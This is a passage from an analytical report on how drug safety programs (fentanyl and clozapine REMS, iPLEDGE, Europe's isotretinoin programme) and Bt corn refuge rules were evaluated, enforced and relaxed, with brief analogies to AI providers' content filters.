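*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to claims from Medicare Part D, the drug benefit for older and disabled Americans. The team included researchers from the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, so it was independent of the manufacturers but not of the regulator. From 2010 through 2014, 10,472 Part D patients filled 99,601 TIRF prescriptions written by 8,619 clinicians. The program took full effect in March 2012, a little before the middle of that period.

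The main estimates are:

| Measure | Monthly trend before | Immediate change | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIRF prescriptions per 100,000 beneficiaries | −0.06 | −1.25 | +0.10 |
| Share of TIRF prescriptions for patients without cancer (percentage points) | −0.22 | −0.21* | +0.12* |
| Share of first TIRF prescriptions for patients without known opioid tolerance (percentage points) | +0.16* | −6.43 | −0.46 |

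\* Not statistically significant.

TIRF prescribing fell by 26.7% when the program began. Prescribing of all opioids, the control series, showed no significant change at that point, so a general move away from prescribing opioids is unlikely to explain the drop.

The drop did not last. Prescribing had been falling by 1% a month before the program, and afterward it rose by 2% a month. At a rise of 0.10 prescriptions a month, the initial drop of 1.25 takes 12.5 months to reverse (1.25 ÷ 0.10), which returns prescribing to its level just before the program. But prescribing would have kept falling by 0.06 a month if the old trend had continued. The gap between prescribing and that trend therefore closes by 0.16 a month (0.10 + 0.06) and disappears after about eight months (1.25 ÷ 0.16).

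| Months after the start | If the old trend had continued | Fitted line with the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.25 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | about 0 |
| 12.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | +0.75 |

(Prescriptions per 100,000 beneficiaries. The starting level follows from the fact that 1.25 is 26.7% of about 4.7.)

These dates are approximate. The confidence interval for the new trend runs from 0.06 to 0.13, so even if the initial drop is right, the return to the old level could take about 10 to 21 months. The straight line also fits the data imperfectly. Prescribing stayed low for about a year, then climbed, and was near its old level from the middle of 2013, so eight months is probably too early. Still, an evaluation that stopped after the first year would have recorded a lasting success.

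Fleischman and colleagues considered whether prescribing recovered because doctors and pharmacists may have needed a year to learn the requirements and enroll. But the number of prescribers fell at the start and never recovered, so a smaller group must have been writing more prescriptions each. The rebound also coincided with rapid growth in prescriptions for the spray Subsys. A jury later convicted executives of its manufacturer of a bribery scheme, and press reports described the company's efforts to guide prescribers and patients through the REMS requirements. If those efforts explain much of the rebound, the enrollment requirement did little to restrain a company willing to help people enroll.

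Prescriptions initially fell by about 27% both for patients with cancer and for those without it, even though FDA had approved these drugs only for patients with cancer. A safeguard that worked as intended would have reduced prescriptions much more for patients without cancer, who received 72% of TIRF prescriptions over the five years.

This finding depends somewhat on who counts as a cancer patient. The main analysis required a cancer diagnosis at a visit in the same calendar year as the prescription. When a diagnosis in any year of the study counted, the share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer fell by 7.2% at the start and then rose by 0.63% a month. By that definition, the program did improve patient selection somewhat, but only temporarily.

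### Why the manufacturers' tolerance figures look worse

The most favorable result concerns opioid tolerance, the condition that matters most for immediate safety. Before the program, an average of 30% of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% in relative terms when the program began, then kept falling by about 2% a month, even while total prescribing recovered.

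Taken literally, the coefficients imply that the share was roughly 7% by December 2014, or about 17% with the slowest decline in the confidence interval. Both figures are far below the 42% that the manufacturers reported to FDA a year later and the 35% to 55%, depending on the drug, that they reported the year after that.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of tolerance. Fleischman and colleagues started from the program's own standard, the equivalent of 60 milligrams of morphine a day for a week. They counted a patient as tolerant if the patient's opioid prescriptions averaged at least that daily dose over the previous 7, 14, 30, 60 or 90 days. Someone who took 100 milligrams a day for two months and then nothing for a month would average 67 milligrams over 90 days and count as tolerant, although after a month without opioids they may well not be. A stricter rule based only on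 the most recent week would classify more people as not tolerant.

The patients probably differed too. Medicare covered only about a quarter of US prescriptions, and 79% of the TIRF prescriptions in the study went to people under 65, who usually qualify for Medicare because of disability or kidney failure. Earlier studies found high rates of opioid prescribing in both groups, so these patients are more likely than others to have been taking enough opioids already.

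Missing records, by contrast, can inflate the estimate. A pharmacy claim exists only if the insurer paid, so a patient who bought opioids with cash may appear to have taken none. This is why the study refers to patients without *known* tolerance. If the manufacturers' data could not follow patients from one pharmacy or insurer to another, the same problem would have inflated their figures more. The periods also differ, since the Medicare data stop at the end of 2014.

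We cannot say how much each of these factors contributed without the manufacturers' exact definition. The decline in the Medicare data is more believable than the final level, because if the definition is too generous, it was too generous both before and after March 2012. The manufacturers' figures bear directly on whether the program was meeting its goal, but a single percentage does not show whether things had been better or worse before.

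An AI provider could run a similar analysis on its API logs from before and after it began to require a filter. It would face the same problem of definition. If it changed how it classified misuse when it introduced the filter, the new classification alone could explain an apparent drop in misuse.

### The Kaiser study of iPLEDGE

For isotretinoin, researchers have counted pregnancies as well as prescriptions. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared iPLEDGE with SMART, the sticker program it replaced, over four years from March 2004. The study covered 8,344 female patients of childbearing potential at Kaiser Permanente, a California health system that holds its patients' prescription records and medical charts. By reading the charts, the researchers confirmed 29 fetal exposures across 9,912 courses of treatment.

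The rate fell from 3.11 exposures per 1,000 courses under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE. The difference was far from statistically significant (P = .69), so one at least this large would be common even if the two programs worked equally well. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk over the course of treatment, was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61. The data are compatible with anything from iPLEDGE cutting the risk by 64% to raising it by 61%.

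Later reviews disagree about this result. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* (Khiali, Gharekhani and Entezari-Maleki, 2018) incorrectly states that the risk "decreased significantly" after iPLEDGE, and its summary table also gives the 9,912 courses as the number of patients. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues, 2025) correctly states that iPLEDGE had not significantly reduced fetal exposure compared with SMART.

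The correct version is also easy to misread, because the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the programs were equally good. The published rates imply 18 exposures in about 5,800 courses under SMART and 11 in about 4,100 under iPLEDGE. At the SMART rate, the iPLEDGE group would have had about 13, so the observed difference amounts to roughly two pregnancies.

By a standard approximation, a study with 29 exposures has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the new program cuts the risk by about two thirds. Confirming a true reduction of 24%, the study's best estimate, would take around 400 exposures, or about 140,000 courses of treatment at these rates. iPLEDGE is large enough to provide that many, but a national comparison would also need equally complete counts of treatments and pregnancies from the years under SMART.

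The study also compared one safeguard with another, because SMART already called for pregnancy tests. It therefore provides little evidence of how many pregnancies either program prevented compared with no program.

### Canada's voluntary program

Canada used a voluntary program with similar content: written consent, two negative pregnancy tests before treatment and two reliable forms of contraception during it. In 2016, a Canadian research network published a study of the program in four provinces. Mohammadhassanzadeh, Sketris and colleagues (2020) summarized the findings in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, a paper on media coverage of the study. The 59,271 female patients had between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment (3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000 users), depending on the definition of pregnancy. The annual rate did not change between 1996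 and 2011.

The Canadian rate is per patient and Kaiser's 2.67 under iPLEDGE is per course, so the higher Canadian figure is not directly comparable. Canadian patients took 102,308 courses in all, which gives a rate of between 1.8 and 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range that includes the Kaiser result.

Comparing the two pregnancy rates can't show that iPLEDGE, which is mandatory and backed by a computer system, works better than Canada's voluntary program. It also can't show that the voluntary program does as well, because the Canadian researchers used administrative health data while the Kaiser team checked charts, and the two populations may differ in age, sexual activity and contraception.

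The Canadian count also depended heavily on the length of follow-up. When the researchers extended it to cover a full pregnancy, up to 42 weeks, they found 1,473 pregnancies, or 24.9 per 1,000 users, even under their stricter definition. About 90% of these ended in miscarriage or termination, so a study of births alone would have missed them.

### Europe's 2018 revision

The European Union has had a pregnancy prevention program for isotretinoin and other oral retinoids since 2003. A systematic review found that doctors fully followed the program in only 6% to 26% of cases when prescribing isotretinoin. In the Netherlands, dermatologists put their compliance at about 90%, but researchers found it was 25%, according to Khiali and colleagues.

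In 2018 regulators revised the program, adding a new patient card and new checklists for prescribers and pharmacists, and putting more emphasis on counseling, pregnancy tests and contraception. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* (Durán, Riera-Arnau and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the change with interrupted time series in six databases from Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The databases covered 10.7 million women and girls aged 12 to 55, of whom 88,992 had used an oral retinoid.

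The revision did not significantly change how many of them used the drugs. Durán and colleagues treated this as a sign of limited impact, but drug use is a weak test of the program, which was supposed to prevent pregnancies during treatment and could have done so without reducing treatment.

Contraception and pregnancy tests are more relevant, but the records were inadequate for measuring them. Four of the six databases could not capture pregnancy tests, and a fifth contained hardly any. In the sixth, from the Spanish region of Valencia, only 5.3% of treatments had a recorded test beforehand, and 4.7% after the revision. Many patients may have taken tests that nobody recorded.

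The available contraception data illustrate why the time series method is useful. Over the study period, the share of retinoid prescriptions that coincided with recorded contraception rose from 5% to 29% in the Dutch database and from 1% to 24% in Valencia. Both increases were gradual throughout, so the time series found no significant change in level or trend when the revision took effect. Someone comparing only the first and last years might have credited the revision. Only the other Spanish database showed a faster increase after the revision, of 0.34 percentage points a month (P = .04).

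For pregnancies, Durán and colleagues compared total counts before and after, without a time series. Retinoid use during pregnancy became less frequent in all five databases with pregnancy data. In Valencia, which had by far the most cases, the rate fell significantly, from 0.75 to 0.42 per 1,000 users.

There are two reasons to doubt that the revision caused this. The main analysis counted only pregnancies with a recorded end date, so it missed those still under way when the data stopped, all of which would fall in the later period. It was also more likely to miss miscarriages and terminations, which is a serious problem given how many exposed pregnancies ended that way in Canada.

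The Valencia researchers must have counted the same women repeatedly, apparently once for each month of use, which makes their rates seem much lower than Canada's. They reported 117,247 "users" before the revision, but the database contained only 15,457 women who had ever used an oral retinoid. Dividing Valencia's 103 cases by the number of women gives about 6.7 per 1,000. Brzeziński and colleagues described a study with a similar rate, 6.6 per 1,000, among 2,575 Estonian women treated with isotretinoin between 2017 and 2020. In that study, 64.7% of the women had no record of effective contraception.

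In their own study in Poland, Brzeziński and colleagues found no pregnancies among 569 patients. They grouped patients by how fully their care had followed the European program and concluded that treatment under it is safe and effective. But because no group had any pregnancies, the study cannot show whether stricter compliance helped. Zero pregnancies among 569 patients is also consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a true rate as high as 5.3 per 1,000, and most of the rates from other countries are not far from that.

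### What each design can show about cause

Only the mifepristone trial randomly assigned who encountered the safeguard first. The groups should therefore have been otherwise alike, even in ways nobody measured, so the researchers can attribute the result to the form. But the trial addressed a narrow question about one document and one visit.

Among the other studies, the Medicare study comes closest to a trial. Its finding of an immediate fall in prescriptions to patients without known tolerance is better evidence of an effect than the continued decline afterward. A sudden drop in March 2012, in TIRF drugs and not in opioids generally, has few plausible causes other than the program. The slower changes over the following years could have had many other causes, because states were expanding their prescription databases, insurers were revising which drugs they covered, and Subsys was gaining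 customers. Removing a rule can provide a further check, as with the schizophrenia drug clozapine, because an effect the rule caused should then fade.

The Kaiser study compared two periods without estimating a trend, so even a significant fall could have come from better contraception or a change in which patients received the drug. Its advantages were confirmed pregnancies and a known number of treatments.

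Healio (2019) reported that Priyank Sharma of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues found a downward trend in pregnancies reported to FDA's adverse event database among isotretinoin patients. They listed iPLEDGE's strict requirements as one possible explanation, along with fewer teenage pregnancies nationally, better access to long-acting and emergency contraception, and "reporting fatigue", meaning that people gradually stop sending in reports.

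Another possibility is that fewer people got the drug. Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began, according to the review by Khiali and colleagues. Fewer treatments would mean fewer exposed pregnancies even if each treatment was as risky as before. In an editorial reported by ConsultantLive, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler argued that a drop in pregnancies is not necessarily a success if people who can have children struggle to get the drug.

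Arash Mostaghimi, a dermatologist quoted in the same article, wanted to know which parts of iPLEDGE work and urged those in charge to "be pragmatic and experiment." The isotretinoin studies cannot show which parts work, because the tests, the contraception rules and the authorization system were introduced together.

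## When regulators relaxed or withdrew a program

A regulator must decide how much evidence it needs before relaxing a safety program. The fullest recent record of such a decision concerns clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that US patients could officially get only with regular blood counts. In June 2025, FDA ended the program that required these counts, even though it had concluded that the risk the program addressed was the same as in 1989.

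### The legal test

Under the U.S. Code, each element to assure safe use must address a specific serious risk listed in the drug's labeling. When FDA considers the burden on access, it must pay particular attention to patients who have serious or life-threatening diseases, functional limitations, or difficulty reaching health care (in rural areas, for example). As far as practicable, the elements must fit existing drug distribution systems.

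A sponsor can propose removing an element at any time if it gives an adequate rationale. FDA can also order a sponsor to propose a change, either to ensure the drug's benefits outweigh its risks or to reduce the burden on the health care system. In a letter about the cancer drug lenalidomide, FDA told the sponsor to support any proposed change with reasons, evidence and an account of how it would likely affect the serious risk, access or burden.

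FDA can remove an element without proof that it has failed, even one that may be doing some good, if the burden is too great. It can also keep an element that nobody has shown to work.

### Clozapine and its blood counts

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that does not respond to other treatment. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine and 4% to an older antipsychotic. But the drug can cause severe neutropenia, a drop in infection-fighting white blood cells to fewer than 500 per microliter of blood, which can lead to fatal infections.

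Regular blood counts can catch the problem early enough to stop the drug. According to an FDA briefing document (2024), 35% of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986 were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly counts in place, about 3% of 585 cases were fatal. Frequent testing also finds milder cases, which lowers the fatality rate without saving anyone, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop.

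The evidence for the blood test's efficacy is therefore fairly strong. Whether the REMS caused more patients to get tested is a separate question, about fidelity.

Clozapine's labeling calls for a neutrophil count every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Manufacturers had run registries to enforce testing since 1989, and in 2015 FDA replaced six of them with a single REMS. It required doctors to report each count and pharmacists to obtain an authorization each time they dispensed the drug, much as in iPLEDGE.

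In practice, FDA enforced only parts of this, and only for some of the time. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024), a set of slides that FDA staff presented to the agency's advisers, gives the history:

| Requirement before dispensing | Nov 2015 | May 2016 | Feb 2019 | Nov 2021 | Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient enrolled | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
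| Baseline count, acceptable latest count or doctor's rationale on file | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prescriber certified | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pharmacy certified | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Latest count up to date | No | No | No | No | No |

("Yes" means that FDA enforced the requirement from that date.)

The clozapine program's website and data transfers failed within months of its approval, so FDA let pharmacies dispense without checking anything. In August 2016, the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the system required a current blood count, and FDA never enforced that requirement. A change of contractor in November 2021 then forced everyone to certify or enroll again, which led to technical failures and long phone waits. FDA again allowed dispensing without authorization, and that exemption lasted until the program ended.

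FDA had a good reason to let the system fail open, because patients who stop clozapine can relapse and be hospitalized. But doing so left FDA with very little to evaluate. An AI provider could have the same problem if it let integrators bypass a faulty filter and never ended the exemption.

### How often patients got tested

The manufacturers' reports showed that more than 90% of participating patients had the expected number of blood counts. These figures covered only patients whose doctors submitted the optional monthly form. FDA estimated that 65% to 75% of clozapine patients took part in any given month. The doctors who regularly submitted the form may also have been the most careful about testing.

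Insurance claims gave a much worse picture. FDA used Sentinel, its system for analyzing claims and health records, to examine more than 200,000 episodes of clozapine treatment. The results for the first six months of treatment, when the labeling calls for weekly counts, were:

| Measure | Jan 2010 – Sept 2015 | Oct 2015 – Dec 2019 | Jan 2020 – Oct 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with no recorded count | 15.8% | 20.1% | 21.9% |
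| Median counts per month, where there was at least one | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Episodes with no gap over 10 days | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |

The last row is a strict standard, since an episode fails if a single count is taken on day 11. Some episodes may also have belonged to patients returning after a short break. When FDA required 180 days without clozapine instead of 30, the median rose to between 3.1 and 3.8 counts a month, which is close to weekly. Even then, only 12% to 17% of episodes had no gap over 10 days.

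Insurance claims can also miss tests. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has nearly complete laboratory records, found that about 70% of its clozapine patients had at least 21 blood counts in the first six months. FDA warned that the VA's finding may not apply to less organized health systems. FDA concluded that doctors were testing, but less often than the labeling recommends during the months of greatest risk.

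The claims data show no sign that the 2015 REMS improved testing. They also don't show that it made testing worse, because the pandemic disrupted the last period and the first period was not a baseline without a program, since the older registries already required blood counts.

The Sentinel figures also stop in October 2021, the month before FDA ended enforcement for good. Extending them would show whether testing fell after that. If it did, enforcement had probably kept testing higher, even though FDA had never insisted on an up-to-date count.

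### The critics and the prescribers

Critics argued that the program kept patients from a uniquely effective drug. De las Cuevas (2025), in *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, cited testimony that delays had led to worse symptoms, hospitalizations and, in some cases, suicide attempts. Palmer, McClanahan and Rodriguez‐Porcel (2025), in *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, made a similar case for patients with psychosis from Parkinson's disease or a related dementia. They described overworked clinicians entering blood counts by hand and rural patients struggling to get weekly tests. They also argued that the existence of a REMS made clozapine seem more dangerous, so doctors used it only as a last resort.

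Testimony can establish that such harm happened, but not how often. FDA first estimated in its briefing document that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) replaced that estimate with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. The count gives some idea of how many people strict enforcement might have kept from getting the drug, but it does not measure how many went without it.

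De las Cuevas also pointed out that neutropenia accounted for only 2.3% of reported deaths among US clozapine patients, far behind pneumonia and other infections. This supports broader warnings, but it is a poor argument against blood counts because successful monitoring would also produce a low number of neutropenia deaths.

Doctors who prescribed clozapine viewed the program more favorably than its critics did. Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked at FDA, surveyed 196 of these doctors between May 2022 and January 2023 for *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (2025). They found that 64% thought the positives of certification outweighed the negatives, and 68% thought the same of the blood testing requirement. But 60% of the doctors agreed that the testing requirement often delayed treatment, and 71% that it was burdensome for patients.

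This result is weak evidence that doctors endorsed the gate. The response rate was 30%, and the survey left out doctors who avoided clozapine altogether, perhaps because of the program. FDA was not enforcing the authorization step at the time. The question also combined the blood test with the rules around it, so a doctor who considered the test clinically necessary, as 77% did, could answer favorably and still want to abolish the reporting.

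The doctors may also have overestimated compliance with the testing schedule. In the survey, 61% said their patients always or almost always kept to it, which is hard to reconcile with the claims data.

### Fourteen votes to one

FDA brought the question to a joint meeting of two advisory committees on November 19, 2024. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records a 14 to 1 vote that safe use did not require doctors to document blood counts, and pharmacists to verify them, through the REMS. The advisers rejected the education requirement by the same margin.

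Most of the advisers expected doctors to keep testing, as they do for other dangerous drugs that have no REMS. Some expected a few patients to go untested but considered this acceptable because untreated severe schizophrenia is also dangerous. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach."

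Healio (2024) identified Walter Dunn as the only member to vote yes on either question. He saw a role for the checks during the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, if FDA streamlined the system and let pharmacies skip the check when it would block treatment.

The data give this idea some support. In the VA study, the rate of severe neutropenia was 9.6 cases per 1,000 person-years in the first three months and mostly around one or two after the first year. A later cohort study, *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan*, found a steeper decline, with the rate about 70 times lower by the third year than in the first.

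But a smaller program might not have saved much work. FDA's staff told the advisers that keeping even the education requirement would mean keeping certified pharmacies and a closed distribution system, because otherwise nothing would link a doctor's training to whether the drug is dispensed. A check early in treatment would also apply to patients who are just starting the drug, when delay is a particular concern.

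On February 24, 2025, FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the program or report counts before dispensing, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025). The program formally ended on June 13. The boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and the testing schedule remain, but the schedule is now a recommendation. De las Cuevas noted reports that some pharmacies and insurers kept applying the old rules after the February announcement.

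### Why FDA let the program go

FDA staff told the advisers that neither the agency nor the manufacturers could determine what the program had contributed, because it had never been fully in force. FDA therefore did not have proof that the program was ineffective. In slides that FDA posted, the manufacturers argued that the program did document monitoring when people took part.

FDA also concluded that the risk of severe neutropenia had not changed. The VA study put the chance of it in the first year at 0.4%, compared with 1.3% on the 1989 label, but FDA was unwilling to assume that the lower figure applied to patients elsewhere.

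The main argument for ending the program was its burden, but FDA also judged that doctors no longer needed it. FDA (2025) stated in a safety notice that prescribers now appear to understand the risk more broadly, that medical training covers it more widely, and that the labeling is sufficient. In the manufacturers' 2024 survey, certified prescribers answered 93% of the questions about the risk correctly.

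This judgment seems to be the weakest part of FDA's case. Knowledge is poor evidence of behavior, and about a fifth of treatment episodes had no recorded count in the first six months even while a program nominally required one. The decision may still have been right, because a fully enforced program might have cut off a large share of patients, and the version FDA was willing to run no longer stopped anyone from getting the drug.

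FDA ended the REMS for six CAR T-cell therapies (cancer treatments made from a patient's own immune cells) in the same month and gave similar reasons. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) reported that FDA cited specialists' established experience with the side effects, along with the burden on the health care system.

### What happened after the removal

Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, published the first interrupted time series on the removal that October. They used health records from 62 US organizations, covering 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and treated March 2025 as the turning point. There was no immediate jump in new prescriptions, but the monthly rate then began to climb. The averages look like a clear success until one compares the rate with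 the number of patients:

| Monthly average | Before March 2025 | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New clozapine patients per 10,000 person-months | 9.86 | 14.99 |
| New clozapine patients | 154 | 140 |
| Person-months at risk (implied by the rows above) | about 156,000 | about 93,000 |
| All patients with a clozapine prescription | 9,503 | 7,682 |

(A person-month is one patient followed for one month.)

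The rate rose by 52%, even though the number of new patients fell by 9%, because the denominator shrank by about 40%. With the original denominator, 140 new patients would have meant a rate of about 9.0, slightly lower than before.

The 40% drop in patients with schizophrenia looks more like missing data than a real change, because prevalence does not fall that much in a year. If records went missing at random, the higher rate could still be correct. But if the patients who remained in the data were sicker or saw doctors more often, they would have been more likely to start clozapine anyway. Preusch and colleagues acknowledged that the denominator had declined and that they could not establish whether the removal caused the increase. The study is therefore weak evidence that access improved.

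It provides no evidence on safety, because it measured prescriptions, not blood counts or neutropenia. No published US study appears to have reported on either since the removal.

Such a study would have to be large. If 1% of new patients develop severe neutropenia in the first year and 3% of those cases are fatal, about three of every 10,000 new patients would die. If testing stopped entirely and the fatality rate returned to 35%, about 35 would die. But the database that Preusch and colleagues used recorded only about 1,700 new patients a year. At the current rates, about 17 of them would develop severe neutropenia and probably none would die, so a study of that size could easily miss a moderate decline in safety. Counting blood tests would give an answer much sooner.

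### Easing the thalidomide-class programs

On November 23, 2026, the FDA ordered changes to the programs for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, drugs that treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma and can cause severe birth defects. Under the existing rules, as NCODA (2026) described them, prescribers complete a monthly survey to get an authorization number, and pharmacies can dispense at most a 28-day supply with no refills.

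OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reported that FDA's order would end the survey that every patient fills out before treatment and the one that women who cannot become pregnant repeat every six months. Doctors could allow home pregnancy tests in some situations. The frequency of testing would stay the same, and patients would still need a confirmed negative test before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. FDA set no deadline, and the old rules apply until it approves the new ones.

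FDA said it issued the order because of the burden on patients, prescribers and pharmacies. It had already allowed the same flexibility for a related drug, iberdomide, approved in August 2026. FDA held that these programs could be less burdensome and still ensure that the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks. It had made much the same argument for isotretinoin in 2023, according to Healio's *FDA issues required iPledge REMS modifications to isotretinoin manufacturers* (2023).

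It made sense to drop the survey for patients who cannot become pregnant, since it does nothing to prevent birth defects, and to keep the pregnancy test, since a positive result stops the drug from reaching a pregnant patient. Allowing home testing is more doubtful. The test is still required, but its results are less reliable, given that some isotretinoin patients falsified theirs.

FDA is also better able to notice problems than it was with clozapine. In another letter on lenalidomide, FDA required the sponsor to count prescriptions from uncertified doctors, dispensing by uncertified pharmacies, dispensing to patients who were not enrolled, and cases in which a pharmacy bypassed authorization. These counts do not measure exposed pregnancies, but FDA can use them to check whether the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing still work.

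### The mifepristone files

A good safety record does not necessarily lead FDA to end a program. *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026), a review in *JAMA*, analyzed 5,239 pages of internal documents from 2011 to 2023, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. The researchers identified five key moments, including reviews of the REMS in 2013 and 2021. The findings on the drug's safety were consistent throughout. FDA generally followed the approach its own scientists favored, which the researchers called cautious, and political interference had limited impact up to that point.

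So FDA kept a REMS for a drug with consistently reassuring results, and ended one for a drug whose serious risk it considered unchanged. These decisions don't necessarily conflict, because a good record under a program can mean either that the drug is safe without it or that the program is working. To tell which, FDA would need to test each requirement separately, as the later randomized trial did for the patient agreement form.

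## Inspections and court rulings on pesticides and banking partners

The FDA often tolerated poor compliance because stricter enforcement could have kept sick people from getting their drugs. Regulators of pesticides and banks rarely face that dilemma, but they also depend on safeguards that one company designs and others carry out. Seed companies had to get farmers to plant some corn without built-in insect protection. Makers of the herbicide dicamba relied on the people spraying it to follow many instructions. Banks that reach customers through financial technology companies (fintechs) often rely on those partners to verify customers' identities.

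### Refuges for insect-resistant corn

Bt corn carries genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produces proteins that kill certain pests. A few insects survive, and if they mate with each other, their resistant offspring can come to dominate the population. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore requires refuges of ordinary corn, where susceptible insects live and can mate with the survivors. The strategy works best when the Bt plants produce enough toxin to kill offspring that inherit only one copy of a resistance gene.

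EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* lists the required refuge sizes. In the Corn Belt, the refuge must be 20% for corn with one toxin against caterpillars and 5% for corn with several. These requirements rise to 50% and 20% in cotton-growing regions because one major pest feeds on both corn and cotton.

A farmer who plants a refuge risks losing part of that corn to insects but shares the benefit of slower resistance with neighbors. An AI integrator that pays for a filter is in a similar position, because much of the benefit goes to people who never use its application.

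EPA has no direct authority over how individual farmers carry out these rules, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016). The agency regulates the seed companies, which must sign contracts with farmers, teach them the rules, measure compliance and deal with violators.

### What surveys and farm visits found

The companies measured compliance in two ways. They paid an outside firm to survey farmers anonymously, and they sent their own staff or seed dealers to visit farms. Jaffe (2009), in *Complacency on the Farm*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, compared the results using company reports obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. These are the compliance rates for 2008:

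| Pests the corn resists | Survey: refuge large enough | Survey: refuge close enough | Farm visits: both rules met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn borers | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| Rootworms | 74% | 63% | 85% |
| Both | 72% | 66% | 86% |

The visits found fewer violations than the survey, even though a visitor can look at the field. A farmer who met both rules must have met the harder one, so the survey implies that at most about 78%, 63% and 66% complied fully. Compliance measured by the visits was 8 to 22 percentage points higher.

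Jaffe gave two likely reasons. The visitors worked for companies that wanted to keep the farmers as customers, and the companies did not choose farms at random or publish how they chose them. Farmers also had less reason to hide a violation in an anonymous survey than from someone who could report them.

Even the surveys may have been too favorable. *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance with Insect Resistance Management Requirements*, which used 2002 polls of Minnesota and Wisconsin farmers, found compliance of 60% to 75%, compared with 80% to 90% in other studies. Its figures were lower because it used a more comprehensive measure of compliance.

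In 2007, when the companies switched from telephone to internet surveys, the share of surveyed farmers growing borer-protected corn who had a large enough refuge fell from 89% to 80%. The new method may explain some of this drop, but farm visits also found a decline, from 96% to 91%, so compliance probably got worse.

From 2011, the industry directed more visits to farmers whose purchase records suggested they had bought too little ordinary seed, according to Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*. This is a sensible way to catch violators, but the results no longer estimate compliance among all farmers, which requires a separate random sample.

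Compliance averaged 75% from 2011 through 2014, and the EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that it was improving. The data came from the companies, and EPA told the auditors that it did not verify them. The national average also concealed a serious problem in the South, where EPA (2018) reported these survey results:

| Southern farmers | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
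| Refuge large enough | 42% | 42% | 46% | 45% | 34% | 7% | 19% |
| Refuge too small | 26% | 24% | 25% | 18% | 25% | 47% | 55% |
| No refuge | 32% | 34% | 29% | 37% | 41% | 46% | 26% |
| Number surveyed | 122 | 112 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 48 | 105 |

The 7% in 2016 represents only three or four farmers, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the 2017 sample was more than twice as large, and its rate was still less than half the 2014 rate. In the northern Corn Belt, 68% to 73% of farmers planted a large enough refuge.

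More education would probably not have solved this. EPA cited an independent survey in North Carolina in which telling farmers why refuges matter did not make them more willing to plant one.

Government inspectors can check such reports, but they also need large enough samples. In Spain, all 250 farmers surveyed about the 2022 season said they had followed the refuge rules, according to the *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report* on Bt corn in the European Union. Portuguese authorities inspected 21 farms in a year with 69 registered plantings and found full compliance. The inspections are better evidence than the farmers' answers, but if the inspectors chose at random, about one planting in ten could have broken the rules without their finding any violation.

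### Penalties that companies rarely used

A farmer's first violation brings a warning letter, more education and another visit the next year. A farmer who violates the rules two years in a row can lose access to that company's Bt corn for a season.

Companies seldom cut off a farmer's access. From 2003 through 2007, farm visits found 541 violations that the companies classed as significant, but Jaffe counted only three farmers who lost access. The companies reported that all the other first-time violators had corrected the problem by the following year. This may be partly true, but the claim rests on the same visits that produced such favorable compliance rates.

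In 2020 EPA proposed mandatory company visits and more recordkeeping by seed dealers, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*. DTN's *How to Save Bt* (2020) reported that violators would also have lost access sooner. After public comments, EPA (2021) published a revised plan, which it expected to finalize in 2022. The announcement highlighted changes to resistance monitoring, reporting and the phasing down of some products, but did not mention penalties for farmers. EPA's web page on refuges links to the revised plan but still describes the two-year rule.

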